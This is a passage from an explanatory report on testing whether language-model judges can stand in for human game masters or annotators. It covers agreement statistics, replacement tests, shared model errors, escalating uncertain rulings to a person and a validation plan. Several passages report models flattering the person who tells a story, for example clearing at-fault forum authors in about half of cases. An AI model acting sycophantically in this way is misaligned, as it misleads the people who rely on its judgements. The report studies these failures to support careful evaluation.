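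Unstated rules may also explain some low scores for essays. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared model judges with human ratings on seven sets of graded judgements. On six of the seven, three language models and a typed decision model called Jev all gave lower scores than people on average. For essays by language learners, 36 per cent of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4 per cent of any model's scores. Rounding accounts for part of this gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

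Model judges also diverge from humans when the categories differ only slightly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a model judge label whether an AI system had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user objected. When two people agreed on the label, the judge matched them only 45 per cent of the time. Merging the four labels into "kept" and "dropped" raised this to 85 per cent. Two referees might likewise agree that a climb fails but disagree on whether the climber makes some progress first.

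Models are sometimes more lenient than human adjudicators, as they are towards persuasive players. A designer can correct a consistent difference in either direction by shifting the model's threshold. In the invented example, this could help with locks and machinery but would do little for persuasion, where the disagreements go both ways.

### Missing knowledge

A model that rules differently from people may have been given less information than they had, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), human annotators read a court's opinion together with the dissent in the same case. Every model agreed with them more when it also read the two texts together than when it read them separately. Similarly, a game master who has run a campaign for months may remember that the guard owes the climber a favour. If the model's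 prompt leaves that out, its ruling may differ because of the missing fact rather than poor judgement.

Models can also miss what a text implies. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three trained people label what teachers wanted from an AI assistant, using a codebook of 72 labels such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". Models and people agreed best on requests that used concrete words for the task, and poorly on labels that required working out an unstated purpose, such as whether a teacher wanted different levels of support for different pupils.

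*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports a similar pattern for texts that use moral language to press a demand. Models relied on surface cues, and people caught more of the implicit cases. But the test set had only twelve texts on which at least 80 per cent of the models disagreed with at least 80 per cent of the people.

Missing specialist knowledge may have a similar effect, as when GPT-4 overlooked harmful advice that dietitians and psychologists noticed. A model referee might similarly overlook that a routine-sounding order takes two days to carry out, which an experienced officer would know.

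### Social and moral actions

Models can be very good at predicting what social behaviour people find acceptable. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate behaviours were in particular situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each participant rated 50 of 555 such combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96 per cent of participants.

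The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Some of the models' errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0 and reading in church 2.7, while people rated them 7.7 and 6.4. Strimling and colleagues found that different models' errors were correlated, so replacing one model with another might not remove them.

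Models that predict Americans' judgments well may do worse for people from other cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies.

Moral disputes are harder for models than everyday manners. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They ran each model once per human verdict on each dilemma, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when people largely agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the average gap for GPT models was about 34 percentage points. With 32 verdicts per dilemma, chance alone would produce a gap of about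 10 points.

In these divided cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict on nearly every run, usually "acceptable". They also gave a narrower range of reasons, with their ten most common values making up 82 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 per cent for people's top ten. One weakness of this comparison is that the models read shortened retellings of the dilemmas, while the forum's users had read the originals.

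Other studies also find that models are lenient towards the person who tells the story. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), 12 of 13 models judged posts from this forum more leniently than people did, and all 13 did so on a second set of moral judgements. The gaps ranged from 2 to 39 percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had found at fault, and on average the models cleared the author in 51 per cent of them. Because that set contains only guilty verdicts, it cannot show whether models are sometimes too harsh.

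Models seem to be harsher when they predict how other people will react. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models expected more punishment and intervention after someone broke a social norm than people reported. A model referee that judges leniently but expects harsh reactions might excuse a player for cheating a merchant, then have the whole market turn on the player. Nobody seems to have tested this in a game.

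Disagreement also depends on which verdicts a model can give. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, models could answer that it was too hard to say. For most models, this answer accounted for the largest share of disagreement with people, ahead of opposite readings. Models also used it more on questions that divided the human annotators. A referee that can answer "cannot tell" might therefore contradict people less often on divisive actions than one that must allow or refuse.

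### Models that are wrong in the same places

The study by Rao and Callison-Burch suggests that when a model and a game master disagree, asking a second model would do very little to settle the matter. They gave 5,003 judgements with human labels to three language models and two typed decision models. Typed models return only probabilities, so one might expect them to make different mistakes from language models.

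Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded judgements and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96 per cent) matched Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would have matched about 50 per cent of the time, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent. More expensive language models repeated 95 per cent of Jev's errors.

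Shared errors make agreement between models weak evidence that a verdict is right. Suppose two models each decide whether to allow or refuse an action, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64 per cent of actions and both wrong on 4 per cent, so a verdict they agree on is right 94 per cent of the time. If instead, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong nine times out of ten, they are both right on 78 per cent and both wrong on 18 per cent. A verdict they agree on is then right 81 per cent of the time, only one percentage point more often than the verdict of a single model.

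An "error" here means a difference from the human label, and some of those labels are debatable. Several people had rated each of 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed on 62. The models may have shared a defensible reading of many of these, but their agreement would still be poor evidence of how a person would rule. On one set of ratings of chatbot replies, the models' average weighted kappa was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels.

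Liu and colleagues found a similar result for teachers' messages. When all five models agreed on a message's label, a human coder had chosen the same label only 63 per cent of the time.

Disagreement between models is a more useful sign that a text is ambiguous. In the more reliable political science tasks, the chance that two randomly drawn models gave a text different labels was about 7.5 per cent when the three people agreed on the label, and 25 per cent when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest sending people the texts on which models disagree. This would find many of the ambiguous cases but miss the errors that all the models share.

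### Who is right when they differ

None of these comparisons shows whether the person or the model gave the better answer. Liu and colleagues tried to find out with 2,560 messages from teachers that people and models had labelled, by having an independent expert compare the labels blind. The models did badly by the usual measure, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.30 between a model's labels and a person's, compared with 0.52 between two people. Random variation explains little of the gap, because four of the models ran twice and had kappas of 0.87 to nearly 1 between runs.

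The expert had a doctorate in education, had taught in schools and had taken no part in the labelling. For each of 855 messages, the expert saw two sets of labels in random order, without knowing who had produced them, and could prefer either one, accept both or reject both. In 555 of these pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of those 555 pairs, choosing the person's labels 265 times (51.5 per cent) and the model's 250 times (48.5 per cent).

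| Model | Share of decisive pairs in which the expert preferred it to a person |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

The near tie depends on which models took part. Without the two weakest, the expert would have preferred the model in 55 per cent of the decisive pairs. Each row covers only about 100 pairs, so neither of the top two models has a clear lead over people.

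An expert who chose at random would also have produced a near tie, and nobody tested whether this expert would make the same choices again. The 21-point gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku is unlikely to have come from random choices, so the expert was responding to something in the labels. But any inconsistency in the expert's choices would pull all the results towards 50 per cent and make a real difference between people and models look smaller.

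The results for individual labels show that an expert can endorse models' uses of a label more often than people's, even when people agree with one another. Human coders had a fairly high overlap of 0.48 on a label for English language skills. When only a model or only a person had applied this label, the expert endorsed 61 per cent of the models' uses and 30 per cent of the human uses. For support at different levels, the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the human uses and 27 per cent of the models' uses. Liu and colleagues conclude that people shared a habit of applying some labels too cautiously, while models overused labels that depend on unstated intentions.

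These percentages are rough, since half of the labels had 18 or fewer contested pairs. The expert also chose between whole sets of labels, so a label could gain or lose credit because of the others in its set. The three human coders had agreed on conventions over three rounds of practice that the expert had not attended, so some of what looked like excessive caution may have been a deliberate rule. A second expert might have sided with the coders, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one expert's preferences cannot show that the human labels were wrong.

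Experts are not always the best authority. In the empathy study, some of the people who had received support also rated it. Crowdworkers agreed with them better than experts did on six of the nine qualities rated, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the recipients and the crowdworkers were being generous. But if the aim is for people to feel understood, their own ratings can't be dismissed.

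## Deciding whether a model can stand in for a human adjudicator

No single kappa works as a pass mark for a model referee, because human agreement varies by task. Voters on MT-Bench agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50, while trained annotators who compared answers with a reference reached 0.80. If the pass mark were 0.60, the MT-Bench voters would fail, and a model could pass on the second task with much lower agreement than the annotators reached. Two statistical tests avoid this problem by using the human adjudicators as the standard.

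### Leaving out one adjudicator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for tasks where at least three people have judged the same items. The analyst sets one person aside, then compares both that person and the model with the remaining people. For verdicts, each one's score on an action is the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict. The analyst then counts how often the model scores higher and how often the excluded person does, counting ties for both.

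In the test proposed by Calderon and colleagues, the analyst leaves out each person in turn and compares the model with that person. The model's rate is the share of items on which it agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does, and the person's rate is defined the same way. The model beats the person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, using a paired t-test corrected for the number of tests. The margin allows for the lower cost of a model, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, which is a winning rate of at least 0.5.

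Suppose game masters A, B and C each allow or refuse the same 100 actions. On 15 actions, all three disagree with the model. On another 26, the model agrees with two of them and disagrees with the third, who is A 15 times, B 9 times and C twice. The other 59 actions are ties.

| Left out | Model at least as good | Game master at least as good | p-value, margin 0.2 | p-value, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
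| A | 85% | 85% | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| B | 85% | 91% | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| C | 85% | 98% | 0.04 | 0.78 |

With a margin of 0.2, the model beats A and B but not C, because the correction for three tests requires a p-value below about 0.027 here. Its winning rate is two-thirds, so it passes. With a margin of 0.1, it beats none of the three.

The result therefore depends on the margin, and the suggested values make the test easiest to pass when the human adjudicators are experts. That makes sense if the main concern is the cost of experts' time, but a wargame may need experts because mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if researchers can justify them, for example by the harm mistakes would cause.

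Rare verdicts are a bigger problem. Suppose all three game masters refuse the same 8 actions out of 100 and allow the rest. A model that allows everything trails each of them by only 8 percentage points, so with a margin of 0.2 it beats all three despite missing every refusal. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives rare verdicts more weight. If the refusals as a group counted as much as the allowed actions, this model would trail by 50 points and fail.

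At least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed with some prompt on nine of the ten datasets. A margin of 0.2 usually required fewer than 100 items, and a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

### Swapping one ruling per action

The first test needs the same people to judge many of the same items, which is awkward when different game masters run different sessions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test needs at least three human rulings per action, but it doesn't matter who made them. It measures how much a panel's agreement changes when the model replaces one of its members, usually with Krippendorff's alpha:

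1. Draw as many actions as the sample contains, with replacement.
2. For each drawn action, pick k human rulings at random, usually three.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's ruling replaces one of the human rulings.
4. Calculate agreement for the human panels (Rh) and the mixed panels (Rm), then calculate Rm − Rh + margin.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

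The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − Rh)

Omar and colleagues set c to 0.1, so disagreement in a panel of three may rise by at most 10 per cent. The factor 3/k shrinks this margin for larger panels, because replacing one of ten rulings changes agreement less than replacing one of three.

One of their datasets contains experts' ratings of news summaries. Human agreement was 0.60, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. These are the results for four models, each with its best prompt:

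| Model | Agreement of mixed panel | Change | Change plus margin | 5th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | +0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 | Fail |

Flash-Lite's average loss was within the margin, but it still failed because the true loss could plausibly be larger.

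The 10 per cent limit applies to the whole panel, so the model itself can differ from people by somewhat more. In a panel of three, the model belongs to two of the three pairs. If it gives each verdict as often as people do, it can disagree with them up to 15 per cent more often than they disagree with one another. For example, if two game masters differ on 20 actions in 100, the model may differ from them on up to 23.

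Because alpha corrects for chance, the model that allows everything also fails this test. In the example with eight refusals, human agreement is 1 and the margin is zero, but agreement in the mixed panel falls to 0.47.

#### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35 per cent) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47 per cent) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably too high, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

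Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on ratings of how persuasive an argument was. On that task, agreement was 0.31 among people and 0.18 or lower in every mixed panel with the standard prompt. A model may therefore be a poor stand-in for a human referee in games where the referee decides whether a speech wins over a guard.

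The test often needs only about 100 items. In simulations with four possible labels, it passed 88 per cent of the models that were better than the human annotators when it used 100 items, and 98 per cent when it used 200. With two labels and 200 items, it passed 82 per cent of the better models, so a study of allow-or-refuse verdicts needs a larger sample. These figures are for independent items. Rulings from the same game may not be independent, so the analyst should draw whole games in the first step.

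The two tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases when the older test used a margin of 0.1. On irony detection, the newer test passed nine models and the older one passed none. Real datasets rarely have an answer key that could show which test is right. One image dataset does, and on it the newer test correctly indicated whether the model was at least as accurate as an average person in 44 of 45 cases.

### What a pass leaves open

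Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with people, and a model that avoids an error people make will look worse than one that repeats it.

A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. Omar and colleagues tested this on 123 people's ratings of whether conversations were safe. Four models passed when panels came from the whole pool, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three all failed narrowly among Latinx raters. With 13 tests per model, some failures could be due to chance, but the pooled results did not show them at all. In a game, the groups to test separately might be military and civilian umpires.

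Passing the test means very little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with human disagreement and even a model that labels at random can pass. In simulations, a random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62 to 92 per cent of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, a designer should first clarify the rule or accept that the ruling is a matter of taste.

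A pass also covers only one replacement per panel, so it doesn't justify filling the whole panel with three runs of the same model.

### Panels of several models

A designer could replace human adjudicators with the majority verdict of several models rather than the verdict of one. This works well if the models' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer.

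The number of independent votes that the panel is worth equals the number of models divided by the design effect, the same correction as for rulings from one game. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel is worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel's predicted accuracy would have been about 94 per cent. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors.

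*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* slightly undervalues panels, because nobody knows which model is best before collecting human verdicts. The nine models averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy, so the panel still beat a model picked at random by 4.5 points. A panel therefore gives some protection against choosing a poor model, but it can't replace human checks.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates a similar loss for other models, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.5 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, which made the margin of error about 40 per cent too small. An analyst who has ten models rule on 100 actions should therefore treat the sample size as 100 rather than 1,000.

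### Passing uncertain rulings to a person

Another option is to let the model rule when it is confident and ask a person when it isn't. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts reach a chosen level of agreement with people. Its system passes uncertain cases to stronger models and gives no verdict if none is confident enough, but a game could send the unresolved cases to a human referee.

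The analyst first collects human verdicts on a calibration set. The analyst then sets a very high confidence threshold for the model and calculates an upper confidence limit on how often the verdicts that meet it disagree with people's. The analyst lowers the threshold step by step, recalculating the limit each time, and keeps the last threshold before the limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the target is 90 per cent agreement, with at most a 10 per cent risk of missing it. At one threshold, the model rules on 200 calibration actions and disagrees with people on 13. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9.4 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent the target allows, so this threshold is acceptable. If the model disagreed on 16, the limit would be about 11 per cent, and the threshold would have to stay higher.

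Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on 500 items, with a target of 90 per cent agreement with human judgments. It judged 56 per cent of pairs of summaries and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 trials, while GPT-4 Turbo never met it when it had to judge every pair. In a game with similar results, a person would still have to make the other 44 per cent of the rulings.

How many cases a person must handle depends on how well the confidence score identifies doubtful verdicts. When one of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts matched people's and another didn't, its stated confidence was higher for the matching one only 55 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Jung and colleagues raised this to 72 per cent by showing the model examples of different people's preferences and averaging its answers over five such sets. Examples with random preferences gave 70 per cent, so most of the gain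 seems to come from averaging over several prompts. Epstein's panel never chose "not sure", which suggests that offering a model that option isn't enough to identify the doubtful ones.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Players can break this assumption by learning which arguments make the model confident. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so a model could reach 90 per cent by agreeing almost always about climbing and only 60 per cent of the time about persuasion. A designer who needs a guarantee for each type of action has to calibrate separately for each type, which requires many more human rulings.

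### Correcting the model's totals

Some users of a simulation care about totals more than individual rulings, such as how often a type of plan succeeds. In that case, the model can rule on everything while people rule on a small random sample, which the analyst uses to correct the total. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its basic form:

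corrected rate = model's rate on all actions − average of (model − human) on the sample

Suppose a model rules on 2,000 actions and allows 62 per cent. On a separate random sample of 100 actions, it allows 12 that the human refuses and refuses 3 that the human allows. It is therefore 9 percentage points too lenient, and the corrected rate is 53 per cent.

The margin of error is about ±7.7 points. If the human allowed 55 of those 100 actions, the human rulings alone would give an estimate of 55 per cent, with a margin of ±9.8 points. The model's rulings add about as much precision as 60 more human rulings, which is useful but far fewer than 2,000. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of human rulings and the amount of disagreement, so running the model on more actions would hardly help.

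The correction sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, according to a finding by Eyre and Madras cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which sets a minimum of 15 human labels. A refinement gives the model less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, but it is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only for large samples.

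The rulings that people judge must also be a random sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most such methods assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this. A game that sends a person the rulings its model is unsure about therefore can't simply reuse them for the correction, because the model is probably worse on them than on the rest. It needs a separate random sample drawn from all rulings, including those the model was sure about.

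Even a perfect correction fixes only the total, not the individual rulings that players had to act on.

### A validation plan for a refereed simulation

Checks that take little effort should come before human rulings. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screen judges for an AI dental hygiene coach by looking for missing or constant scores, comparing judges with one another and testing for bias towards a judge's own model family. They stress that judges that pass may all be wrong in the same way, and they propose a final stage, not yet carried out, in which experts grade without seeing the judges' scores.

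In that stage, a judge would stay if its agreement with experts were "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with one another. This rule is flawed because almost every judge would pass it if there were only a few expert grades. The two replacement tests are safer for the final decision because a small sample makes them harder to pass.

Here is one way to validate a model referee for a game whose verdicts are "succeeds", "fails" and "needs a roll". The numbers are a reasonable starting point, not a standard.

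A suitable test set has 300 actions, ten from each of 30 past games, with 60 from each of five types, such as movement, combat and persuasion. It should include routine actions, borderline ones and ones that clearly break the rules. If rulings in the same game have a correlation of 0.1, these 300 actions are worth about 158 independent ones. Recording how common each type is in real play makes it possible to reweight the overall results. Games used to write and choose the prompt should not be in the test set.

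**Collecting human rulings.** At least three experienced adjudicators should rule on every action, with the same rules and game history as the model but without seeing its rulings or one another's. At two minutes per ruling, this takes each person ten hours. They should also mark any other verdict they would accept, and rule on 50 of the actions again a month later to measure how often their own rulings change.

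The test should run the model three times on every action with the settings the game will use. It should then run the model with the verdict options in a different order and, where players oppose each other, with their plans swapped.

To test the effect of wording, an evaluator can rewrite 60 actions to add a claim of expertise or a pseudo-logical argument without changing the facts. The evaluator then gives them to the model and to a second group of game masters, each of whom sees only one version of any action.

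**Fix the decision rule in advance.** Before anyone sees the results, write down the margin, the treatment of "cannot tell" and the largest acceptable difference in leniency. Then report the following:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Can the model replace one of the adjudicators? | Human alpha, mixed-panel alpha and the AltRA result, resampling whole games |
| Is it too lenient or too harsh? | Difference in average chance of success |
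| Does it stop what people stop? | Share of the actions all adjudicators fail that the model also fails |
| Where does it differ from people? | Disagreement for each type, minus the average of the human disagreement and the model's noise floor |
| Would people accept its rulings? | Share of its verdicts that adjudicators marked as acceptable |
| Does order matter? | Share of verdicts that change, minus the noise floor |
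| Does wording matter? | Change in verdicts for the model and for people |

Sixty actions are too few for a separate replacement test on each type. If the model's results on one type look poor, the designer should keep a human adjudicator for that type and test the model again on new actions.

Each result should also be reported with the number of rulings behind it. If all three adjudicators rule that only 12 actions fail and the model agrees on 10 of them, it has caught 83 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 98 per cent. This is enough evidence to claim that the model catches many failing actions, but not that it catches most of them reliably enough to work alone.

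The designer should test the model in live games, because a fixed list of actions can't show how one ruling affects the next. For a few sessions, a human referee should run the game and commit to each ruling before seeing the model's. The designer can then look for the first serious disagreement in each session, where the game would have started to go differently under the model's rulings.

Once the model is in use, the same counting applies to the simulation's conclusions. If a finding such as "the alliance collapses" depends on six rulings, three people can review all six in under an hour. If it depends on 200, they can review a random sample and use it to correct the total. Each new version of the model needs to repeat at least the automatic runs on the stored actions, which already have human rulings.
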